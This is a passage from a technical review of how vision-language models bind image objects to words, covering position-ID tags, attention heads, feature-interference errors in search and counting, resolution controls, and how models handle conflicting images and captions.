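*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) looked for the same kind of tag in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In its Shapes task, an image shows two 3D objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text identifies each object only by colour and says which lettered item it contains, for example that the green object contains item P. The model is then asked what the sphere contains. It needs both inputs to answer, because the text never mentions a sphere and the image doesn't show the letter.

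Their hypothesis has three content vectors and three tags for each object:

$$Z_{O_k} = f_O(O_k) + b_O(k), \quad Z_{C_k} = f_C(C_k) + b_C(k), \quad Z_{I_k} = f_I(I_k) + b_I(k)$$

$O_k$ is the object in the image, $C_k$ is the colour word, and $I_k$ is the item's letter. The model should answer with the letter whose tag matches the object's tag.

If the model links an object to words about it through a shared tag, it should be possible to replace one part without disturbing the rest, a property called factorizability. Saravanan and colleagues saved the activations for everything before the question. They then replaced the activations for the first object's image tokens, for example a green sphere's, with those for the first object in another example, such as a blue cone. When they asked what the cone contained, the model preferred item P, even though the text said the green object contained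 P. The cone's tokens carried the same tag as the sphere's, and the model used that tag to match the cone with P.

The model needed the colour to form the link, because the word "green" was the only thing connecting item P to the sphere. It had already processed that word alongside the original image, and once the link existed, the colour no longer mattered. Replacing the activations of the colour words made no difference either.

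In the second test, Saravanan and colleagues checked whether the tag depends on the tokens' position in the sequence. LLaVA-OneVision adds information about token order only when it computes attention, so researchers can change tokens' apparent positions without changing their activations. The team gradually moved the apparent positions of the two objects' tokens past each other. The model still gave the correct letter for each object, so the tag is not simply the tokens' position.

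Finally, they swapped the tags directly, using the same method as Feng and Steinhardt. They estimated the difference between the two object tags from pairs of examples in which the same object came second in one and first in the other:

$$\Delta_O \approx \text{mean}\left[Z_{O'_1} - Z_{O_0}\right]$$

The researchers added $\Delta_O$ to the first object's tokens and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the colour words and the items. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original pairing.

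| Tags swapped | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Objects | 0% | 5% |
| Items | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The estimates came from shapes, colours and letters that didn't appear in the test, which is good evidence that the tags don't depend on content. The swaps changed only activations from before the question, so the link must have existed before the question, which counts against loose coupling, at least in this task.

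The experiment doesn't establish what the tag consists of. The objects always occupied the same two places in the image, so the tag could be a record of location. The image also comes before the text in the prompt, so its tokens can't carry a tag for the order in which the text mentions the objects. More likely, the tag on the image tokens reflects an object's place in the picture, and the words "green object" pick up that tag when the model matches them to the sphere. The position test can't rule this out, because it didn't change any location information inside the activations.

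### Position IDs

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found location tags in Qwen2-VL-7B, which they called position IDs. They showed the model a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the one left out. In layers 19 and 20, the activations at the last token clustered by that object's location. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by its colour and shape. The model seems to find the object's location first, then use it to retrieve the object's features.

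To find the attention heads responsible, they patched one head at a time. Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. The prompt mentions the red square, so the model should continue with "blue". A second image has the same objects in swapped places, so the blue circle is on the left. Assouel and colleagues copied a head's output at the last token from the second run into the first. If the head's output represents the location of the object to be named, it will now indicate the left side, where the first image has the red square, and the model should answer "red". They measured the effect with a causal mediation score:

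$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)$$

$M(c)[a]$ is the model's raw output score for answer $a$ in the original run $c$, and $c^*$ is the same run with the patch. Here $a$ is "blue" and $a^*$ is "red". If the patch moves "red" from 4 points behind "blue" to 1 point ahead, then $s = 1 - (-4) = 5$.

The heads with high scores were mostly in layers 18 to 21, and Assouel and colleagues named them position ID heads. In a second test, the object to be named stayed in the same place but had different features, for example a green star instead of the blue circle. A head that makes the model answer "green" must be passing on features, since the location is the same. These feature retrieval heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27 and attended mainly to that object's image tokens.

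The next experiment edited the position IDs in the image itself. An attention head compares a query vector from the token receiving information with a key vector from each token that could supply it. The closer the match, the more it passes on of that token's value vector. If feature retrieval heads use position IDs to find an object, the IDs should be in the keys of its image tokens. Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys at two places, A and B, over many images, then used it to swap the IDs of the objects there:

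$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}_x[x_B - x_A], \qquad K_{A'} = K_A + D_{A\to B}, \qquad K_{B'} = K_B - D_{A\to B}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the average keys of the objects at A and B in image $x$, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the keys in the image they edited. They then asked the model for the colour of the shape at A in images with four objects. When they made the swap in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the object at B in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The swap was much less effective in the layers before 21, or in all layers at once. The swap did not change the values, so the colours stayed where they were and the model retrieved the wrong one.

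The later version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), adds six models: Qwen2.5-VL at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. It renames the position ID heads "ID selection heads" and describes an earlier group, the ID retrieval heads, which find the location of an object mentioned in the prompt and are mostly in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL. The researchers also edited the IDs in realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. With the best settings for each model, these edits redirected the answer more than 79% of the time for all three kinds of head in all seven models.

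Other studies also found the location tag in the words. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 11 VLMs images of an object in different cells of a grid. They took the activation at the word for the object and subtracted its average over all cells, which left a vector for the location. Adding such vectors to the activations at the words in questions about photographs flipped the model's preference between "left" and "right" in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length flipped it in 29.5%, so a good part of the effect came from simply disturbing the activations.

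The clearest evidence of how a word gets its tag comes from *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as a star. Then they patched in activations from a run with a different image and question. They designed each pair of runs so that the answer would show whether a patch had transferred the requested shape, the layout of the image, the location of the right panel or the final letter.

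Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21, called binding heads, mattered most at the word for the shape. Copying these heads' outputs from one run into another made the model read the letter from the panel that was correct in the first run in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. The outputs therefore carried a location. In a separate search, copying only the queries of the most important heads transferred the requested shape, and copying only the image keys transferred the layout. So the heads match the word "star" to the star in the image and add its location to the word's representation. Later heads use this location to read the letter.

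The binding heads also link the model's own words to the image. When a question had several correct answers, the heads connected each letter the model had just written to its panel, and the model continued from that panel. Gandikota and colleagues changed the image keys so that the last letter appeared to come from one panel further right, and the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases.

### How much the image encoder contributes

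Some of this location information comes from the vision encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2-VL at 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B on images with three objects in a row or column, using questions about an object to one side of another. Linear probes could decode the order of the objects from the encoder's output, before the language model had processed it. The probes also worked on the background, where whole strips of tokens carried the position of the nearest object.

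Cui and colleagues then swapped the tokens of the left and right objects with tokens from another image, keeping the colours the same. This reliably changed the answer only when they also swapped the strips of background around the objects. When they removed the location information from the encoder's output, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and tags appeared on the object tokens in the middle layers of the language model. They conclude that the language model's own tags are mainly a backup for the encoder's.

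Differences in the edits and questions may explain why Assouel and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect answers by editing only the objects' own tokens. They changed the keys in the layers that retrieve features and asked a question that named the object. Cui and colleagues replaced whole activations and asked about an object's position relative to another, for which the surrounding layout matters more. Saravanan and colleagues also got their best results when they extended the edited area by three tokens on every side of each object, from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11 tokens. This suggests that their tags, too, extended beyond the object.

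### Binding errors

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs were also less distinct in such scenes, both at the words in the caption and at the last token. In the first version of their paper, they tested whether the less distinct IDs cause the errors. They replaced the last token's activation at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL with the average activation from scenes with distinct objects where the missing object was in the same place. With nine objects, shared features had lowered accuracy from 99% to 89%, and the replacement raised it to 94%. With sixteen, shared features had lowered it from 79% to 59%, and the replacement raised it to 70%.

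The later version patched only the ID selection heads, in four models:

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | After the patch | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Poor position IDs evidently cause some of the errors. But even when the patch supplied the correct location, more than two thirds of the gap remained in three of the four models. Assouel and colleagues attribute the small gain in LLaVA-1.5-7B to position IDs that are imprecise even when the objects in a scene are distinct. Other errors may arise later, when the model retrieves the features. The abstract's statement that binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms" is therefore too strong.

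It is also unclear whether binding errors arise more in the encoder or in the language model. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) combined object tokens from an image with background tokens from a copy whose background had been blacked out, and vice versa. It kept the encoder fixed and concludes that binding fails mainly in the language model. But Cui and colleagues fixed 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors on COCO photographs and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's by amplifying the location information in the encoder's output. Using random directions instead fixed 10% and 13%. Perhaps the encoder supplies the location, but too weakly for the language model to use it reliably.

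### Whether a shared tag counts as integration

The tags in the Shapes task form a linked representation, not a merged one, because the sphere's appearance stays in the image tokens and the letter P stays in the text tokens.

There is a good case that a model has bound the facts about each object if it can retrieve the right ones, wherever it stores them. Object-file theories of human vision support this view. They hold that the visual system opens a temporary file for each object, identifies it by the object's location rather than its appearance, and can then add or correct features. Someone who sees a bird in the distance and then realises that it is a plane still experiences a single object throughout. The blue cone that inherited item P from the green sphere is a rough parallel. Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs to a related proposal by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, that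 the visual system has indexes that pick out objects without describing them.

But a position ID may belong only to a place, whereas an object file follows its object when the object moves. The experiments above used still images with objects mostly well apart, so a tag for the place and a tag for the object would give the same results. A better test would move an object between two video frames, or let two objects cross paths, and check whether each object keeps the facts given for it in the text.

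A tag also doesn't reconcile the information it links. If the image shows a blue cone and the text calls it green, a shared tag lets the model retrieve either colour but doesn't help it notice the conflict or choose between them. When people combine sight and sound, they link the two estimates and then weigh them against each other. The cone experiment can't show whether VLMs also do this weighing, because the researchers held the text's activations fixed, so the model couldn't reprocess the text with the new image.

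Linking may still lead to merging later. Gandikota and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name shapes in several languages and found that the heads that read the image produced nearly the same output whatever the language. Other heads then determined the language of the answer. So once the model uses the tag to find an object, it seems to retrieve a general concept such as "circle". The researchers didn't test whether the model represents the concept the same way when it comes from a text description.

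On balance, these tags are a form of cross-modal binding, because they link particular words to particular objects and swapping them changes the model's answers predictably. They are weaker evidence that the model represents each object as a unified whole, since it could keep such links without comparing or combining what the image and the text contain.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial scenes and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The Shapes task uses only two objects, as did the images Assouel and colleagues used to identify the attention heads. This is a serious limitation if tags in VLMs weaken in the middle of a list, as *Mixing Mechanisms* found for text, because testing for that requires at least three objects.

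## Why features get mixed up in crowded scenes

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that interference between similar objects, a source of binding errors, also explains why VLMs fail at tasks as different as search, counting and analogy. They tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini Ultra 1.5 from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

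### Four tests from 2024

The search test followed Treisman and Gelade. In the easy version, the four models had to say whether an image with 4 to 50 red circles contained anything green, and all four were always right. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. They were right about 90% of the time with five objects, but accuracy dropped substantially as the number grew. Since the models handled up to 50 objects in the easy version, the difficulty came from distractors that shared a feature with the target rather than from the number of objects alone.

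In the counting test, accuracy was very high for up to five objects and fell sharply from six onward. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects looked the same. When the objects are identical, the model can't attach one object's colour to another's shape by mistake, so the errors in those scenes can't be illusory conjunctions. They suggest that the model fails to keep the objects separate, which is a different part of the binding problem.

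The models failed both tests even though they were prompted to describe each object in writing before answering.

For the third test, the models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, and object $i$ shares its colour with $c_i$ others and its shape with $s_i$ others, the number of triplets is

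$$T = \sum_i c_i s_i$$

A scene with twelve objects, one for each combination of four colours and three shapes, contains 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 triplets, because each object can be grouped with one of 2 others of the same colour and one of 3 others of the same shape. If all twelve objects have different colours, there are no triplets. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects.

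In the last test, a visual analogy, the models saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". Splitting the three pairs into separate images raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at naming all the features from 85% to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every analogy either way. Gemini improved only from 56% to 60%, although it could list all the features correctly in both conditions, so mixed-up features can't fully explain its errors.

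### The likeness to hurried human vision

People make similar errors when they see a display too briefly to attend to each object in turn. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that human accuracy at the hard kind of search then falls quickly as objects are added, and that people can reliably judge the number of objects without counting only when there are no more than about four to six.

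*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three small Google models (two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) on the same images, which contained 4 to 256 objects. The models answered without reasoning first. Across 18 kinds of search, their error rates correlated strongly with people's error rates (0.82) and even more strongly with people's response times (0.91). In the hardest searches with many objects, the models were wrong 40% to 50% of the time, which is close to guessing.

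The models' errors were less like people's. When the models looked for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, they reported one in more than half of the largest displays that had none. Illusory conjunctions would produce this result. But in 3D scenes where the target also differed in texture from some distractors, the models mostly missed it and almost never reported one that wasn't there, so a bias toward answering "yes" or "no" must explain part of the pattern. When the target was absent, people were more accurate and usually took longer to answer than when it was present.

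### The cost of reusable features

Campbell and colleagues trace the errors to the way the models reuse features across objects. Reuse is helpful because a network with one code for "red", instead of separate codes for red squares, red circles and red flowers, can apply what it learns about one red thing to all the others. But it also makes the codes for a red square and a red circle overlap, so the two objects can interfere with each other.

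A simplified calculation shows why the overlap matters most in crowded scenes. Suppose a model searches for a green L by giving each object attention according to how well it matches that description. If the target has a similarity of 1 to the description and each of $n$ distractors has a similarity of $s$, the target's share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\beta(1-s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours the better match. Take $\beta = 8$ and distractors that share one of the target's two features, so that $s = 0.5$. The target then gets 92% of the attention among 5 distractors but only 52% among 50. If the distractors share nothing with it ($s = 0$), it gets 98% even among 50.

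*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses overlapping codes built from reusable features or a separate code for each combination of features. The researchers showed it 16 coloured letters, one per image, and compared its internal vectors for them. The similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable features and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46) also fitted the first pattern better.

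The researchers then gave Qwen images with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. Among the distractors, Qwen attended mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. They conclude that this attention causes the binding errors, but the measurement alone doesn't establish that. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) explains that people also narrow their search to objects of the right colour, which makes it more efficient. Attending to similar objects becomes a problem only if the model can't then tell them from the target.

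Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, linked the overlap to errors more directly. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, they computed an average vector for each of 36 coloured shapes from images that showed one shape at a time. To check that the models use these vectors, they took scenes with several shapes, removed the part of each image token that pointed toward, for example, "red square", and added the same amount in the direction of "blue triangle". Qwen then reported the new object instead of the old one in 78% of cases, Gemma in 75% and InternVL in 36%.

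Savietto and colleagues next had the models search for a coloured shape in images with 2 to 40 objects. They grouped the images by how similar the closest distractor's vector was to the target's. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Similar distractors made the models miss targets and report absent ones. These correlations are between group averages, so they overstate how well similarity predicts the answer for a single image. A crowded image is also more likely to contain a close match, so part of the apparent effect of similarity may come from the number of objects.

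### Pointing to one object at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* also tested whether a VLM can deal with objects one at a time, as people do, by pointing, or writing down each object's coordinates. The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give only the answer and another to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

For search, both versions were trained on 2,000 scenes that contained at most one target. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target, even when its combination of colour and letter had not been a target in training. But only the pointing version still worked when the scene contained several targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier. The direct version had evidently learned a shortcut that depended on there being only one target.

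For counting, the models trained on scenes of 6 to 10 objects and were tested on scenes of 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% on larger counts. The direct version never had to give a number above 10 during training, which weakens this result as evidence about binding. The pointing version's format also helped, because it numbers each object in turn and the last label gives the total.

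The numbering doesn't explain the whole benefit. The model did worse when the researchers kept the labels and descriptions but replaced the coordinates with dots, and also when they put the description before the coordinates. Giving the location first seems to help the model retrieve the right features, which fits the evidence that VLMs use position IDs to look up objects.

Pointing also changed what happened inside the models. After training, Qwen attended more to the target and much less to the distractors. In Molmo-7B, an open model that its developers had trained to point, attention in layer 19 centred on the object whose coordinates the model was writing. When the researchers replaced this attention pattern with one from a later object, Molmo gave the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between.

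The paper's statement that pointing "eliminates binding errors" holds at most for its artificial scenes. On photographs of people and objects, the pointing version did better at larger counts, but both versions struggled even with counts in the range they had trained on. Pointing spreads the work over many passes through the network, each handling only one object, and doesn't improve binding within a single pass.

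### What newer models can do

By mid-2026, the strongest models had largely overcome the search failure. Wick tested whether six model configurations could tell if a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table gives accuracy on the largest display, which had 32 letters.

| Model | How it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single pass | 50% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning first | 54% |
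| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single pass | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning if it chose to | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reasoning first | 98% |

Much of this improvement came without step-by-step reasoning. In a single pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90%, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 typically produced only about five tokens per image, which left almost no room to check letters one by one. Each figure is based on 50 images, so Sonnet's gain from reasoning was only four more correct answers. Even with reasoning, o4-mini stayed near chance.

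GPT-5.5 behaved more like a person searching item by item. When the target was present, it used about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to the display. But its token use rose less steeply when the target was absent, the reverse of the human pattern.

Counting has improved too, but much less evenly. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Jia, Geng and colleagues asked nine models to count the black dots in an image, and estimated the largest number up to which each model was exactly right at least 80% of the time. The table covers seven of the models. Some models reason in hidden tokens even when the prompt asks only for a number, so the researchers also tried turning this reasoning off.

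| Model | Hidden reasoning tokens (median) | Exact up to | With reasoning off or at its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 1,894 | 3 dots | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 6 dots | No reasoning to remove |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 122 | 7 dots | 4 dots |
| GPT-5 mini | 128 | 7 dots | 2 dots |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 20 dots | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 482 | 150 dots | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 480 | 150 dots | 120 dots |

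The two best models can count far beyond the 2024 limit of about five objects. But they can't answer without reasoning, and Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 500 tokens even at its lowest setting, so their scores don't show how many objects they can count in a single pass. Claude Sonnet 5 is a better guide, since 90% of its answers involved no hidden reasoning, but its limit of 20 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 50.

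Photographs remain difficult. With 8 to 80 objects in the picture, the nine models were exactly right between 11% and 52% of the time, and the best model was right only about 20% of the time when there were more than 60 objects. Some such errors have causes other than binding. *VisualOverload* (2025) found that many of the errors in very dense scenes were refusals or blank answers, which it scored as a count of zero. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) proposes that a model can represent the right count internally and still give the wrong answer.

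Tools helped less than the pointing experiments might suggest. Jia and colleagues let the models place numbered tags on an image and look at the result before answering. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, this clearly helped only one of the nine models, Qwen3-VL-32B, which improved from 66% to 79%. On dots, it lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 48% to 18%. GPT-5 mini placed its tags inaccurately, often on empty background. Pointing apparently helps models count only if they can point precisely.

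Other aids also had mixed effects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on dots from 36% to 58% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%. Letting the models zoom in on parts of the image raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 25% to 28% on a set of dot images and dense photographs, but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 32% to 25%.

The strongest models no longer have trouble searching among 32 letters or counting a few dozen simple dots, as models did in 2024. Accurate counting in crowded photographs remains unsolved, and smaller models still fail at all of these tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already perfect at visual analogy, so that was never a general failure. Neither Wick nor Jia and colleagues repeated the scene-description test, which is the most direct test of whether a model attaches each colour to the right shape.

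Newer benchmarks test for this error in more complex scenes. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests models on the attributes of one object among many similar ones. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a binding error only if it matches another object of the same kind in the image. This is a better measure than plain accuracy, though a random guess can also match another object.

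### Whether low resolution explains the errors

Crowded scenes usually contain small objects, so a model might fail simply because it can't make out their shapes. The perfect scores in the easy search from 2024 don't rule this out, because that task needed only colour, which stays visible when an image is blurred. Splitting a scene into several images reduces the number of objects per image, but it may also give each object more image tokens, so any improvement could come from either change.

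Zhang and colleagues' results provide a better comparison. Their models were highly accurate at finding a yellow square among yellow circles, even in large displays, though errors rose somewhat in 3D. The models could therefore make out the shapes, but they did much worse when they had to combine shape with colour. With 256 objects, they also missed about half of the plain yellow squares among textured yellow ones. That task doesn't require combining features, so a loss of fine detail is a likely cause.

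Wick tested resolution directly by blurring displays of 16 and 32 letters while keeping the layout and colours the same. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target when the letters were only smears a few pixels wide. This shows that good models don't need sharp letters, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o failed on the sharp ones. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that mean accuracy rose by only 2.85 points when image width increased from 384 to 1,152 pixels. But its counting questions were about pictures that contradict common knowledge, and it attributes the errors to memorised facts, so the result is weak evidence about crowding.

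The pointing experiments offer stronger evidence against the resolution account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled scenes with several targets after learning to point, although its images were no sharper than those the direct version received, so the image tokens must have contained enough detail. Campbell and colleagues' counting test also supports the interference account, since the same number of objects was easier to count when the objects had different colours and shapes.

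Resolution still matters to some extent, as Huang and colleagues found for CLIP. It may matter most in dense photographs, where objects can be tiny and partly hidden. None of these controls separates the effects of poor detail from those of interference in such photographs.

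## What models do when an image and a text disagree

Suppose a photograph shows a blue cup and the text beside it calls the cup red. A shared tag can link both colours to the same cup, but it doesn't determine which one a VLM reports. Researchers can use a cue conflict like this to see how the model handles the contradiction.

When an image and a text disagree, the model might blend them. This is easy to recognise with quantities. If the image puts a marker at 0.4 on a ruler and the text puts it at 0.6, a blended answer falls in between. Colours and kinds of object seldom have a sensible midpoint, so a blend shows up only in the probabilities. If a photograph shows a blue cup and the text describes a red one, the text makes the answer "blue" less likely than it would be from the image alone. The model might instead follow one input and ignore the other, or it might keep both and report that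 the cup is blue in the photograph and red in the text.

An answer that gives the image's colour and the text's colour separately is hard to reconcile with a fully merged representation, because a single estimate of the colour would not record which input supplied what. An answer that blends the two is less informative, because the blending could happen early in processing or only at the decision, as with ventriloquism. An answer that follows one input suggests that the two are loosely coupled, but only if the other input also has no effect on the probabilities of the possible answers.

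### Mismatched captions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with a caption about a cat. They asked four VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, either what was in the image or what the caption said. The models were LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Four of the five datasets contained common objects, and the fifth contained birds of different colours.

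When the image and caption disagreed, nearly all the models were less accurate than when they received only the input they were asked to report, and most wrong answers named the content of the other input. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting captions than when reporting images. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it reported the image correctly only 34.5% of the time and the caption 98.3% of the time. CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide, so they may have contained too little detail to outweigh the caption. When image and caption agreed, accuracy was often higher than with a single input.

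*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had described a more general bias, a "blind faith in text". Models given an image with relevant but false text tended to follow the text. The bias was stronger in open models than in commercial ones, and weakest in Claude Sonnet. It also varied among open models. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, preferred the text in 29% of cases when the text was false and 13% when it was correct. The questions were about the image, so they could reveal too much trust in text but not too much trust in images. By asking about captions as well, Hua and colleagues found two models with a bias toward images.

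They next tested whether the models had lost the information left out of their answers. After the early layers, linear probes could decode the labels of both the image and the caption from the activations, whichever input the question was about. Another linear probe could distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, and its accuracy rose through the network to nearly 100% in the last layers.

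The mismatch result is more informative about binding. A linear probe can't compute whether two separately stored labels agree, so the models must have compared the image with the caption, at least to some extent. However, the comparison became readable later than the contents of the image and caption did, and loose coupling also predicts a late comparison.

If both contents are available, something else must decide which one the model reports. Hua and colleagues suspected that one of them dominates the model's representation. To measure this, they took the activations for all the mismatched pairs in a dataset and sorted them into as many clusters as there were labels, using a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors. They then checked whether the clusters followed the images or the captions. Their score, the V-measure, combines two quantities:

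$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Here $C$ is the label, $K$ is the cluster and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. $h$ is high if the label can be predicted from the cluster, and $c$ is high if the cluster can be predicted from the label. If each cluster contained all the pictures of one kind of object, with all sorts of captions, $V$ would be 1 for the image labels and near 0 for the caption labels.

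Across all combinations of model, dataset and requested input, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between the two scores (the requested input's score minus the other's). When asked about the image, Qwen2.5-VL had a gap of −0.28 and an accuracy of 31% on CIFAR-100, compared with +0.57 and 92% on Pascal VOC, a dataset of larger photographs. On Pascal VOC, its activations clustered by image when the question was about the image and by caption when it was about the caption. On CIFAR-100, they clustered by caption in both cases.

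That figure comes from the last layer, where the activations produce the answer. If a model is about to write "cat" for every picture with a cat caption, its final activations will cluster by caption. The correlation is therefore better evidence of whether the model followed the image or the caption than of why it did so.

### Attention heads that favour one input

To find the cause, Hua and colleagues examined individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL. They multiplied each head's output at the last token of the prompt by a number between −10 and 10 and observed how the answers changed on 100 mismatched image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC. Some heads, which they called promotion heads, each pushed the answer toward the same input every time, either the image or the caption. Router heads pushed it toward whichever input the question asked about. Scaling down a router head's output made the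 model choose between the image's content and the caption's more or less at random.

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when the output of one head of each type was multiplied by ten. All three heads had been selected using Pascal VOC.

| Question about | Dataset | Unchanged | Router head | Image promotion head | Caption promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
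| Image | CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| Image | Bird colours | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Caption | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Caption | Bird colours | 78.1% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 95.6% |

Each promotion head helped with one kind of question and hurt with the other. The router head mostly helped with both, although it lowered accuracy on captions about bird colours, and more than half of the answers about CIFAR-10 images were still wrong. Multiplying a head's output by ten takes it far outside its normal range, so the experiment shows which way a head can shift the answer but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

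A router head can work only if the model keeps the contents of the image and the caption separate enough to promote one without the other. This fits a linked representation or loose coupling better than a merged one. But a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat describe different animals, so there would be little reason to merge them. The result would be stronger evidence if the image and caption had disagreed only slightly.

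### Keeping track of the source

To report what a caption says, a model has to keep track of which information came from the caption. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) treats this as a binding problem in its own right. The tag here would mark which input the information came from, rather than which object it describes.

They tested 11 open VLMs on photographs with captions from unrelated photographs, and asked for the content of one or the other. To rule out a reliance on order, they put the image first in half of the tests and the text first in the other half, except for InstructBLIP, which always takes the image first. A language model judged whether each answer described the image, the caption or neither. Leaving out the answers that described neither, they calculated

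$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{answers from the requested input} - \text{answers from the other input}}{\text{answers from either input}}$$

A model that gives 90 answers from the right source and 10 from the wrong one scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the request made no difference, and −1 means the model always answered from the wrong source.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0. Larger models generally did better. Models whose input format places marker tokens before and after the image also generally did better, but they are also newer, which could explain part of the difference.

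To test how much the labels matter, Hua and colleagues altered them in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B. In one condition, they removed the word "Caption" before the text and the markers around the image. In another, they swapped the labels, putting "Caption" before the image and the image markers around the text. If the models relied on labels alone, removing them should have reduced selectivity to zero, and swapping them should have reversed the answers.

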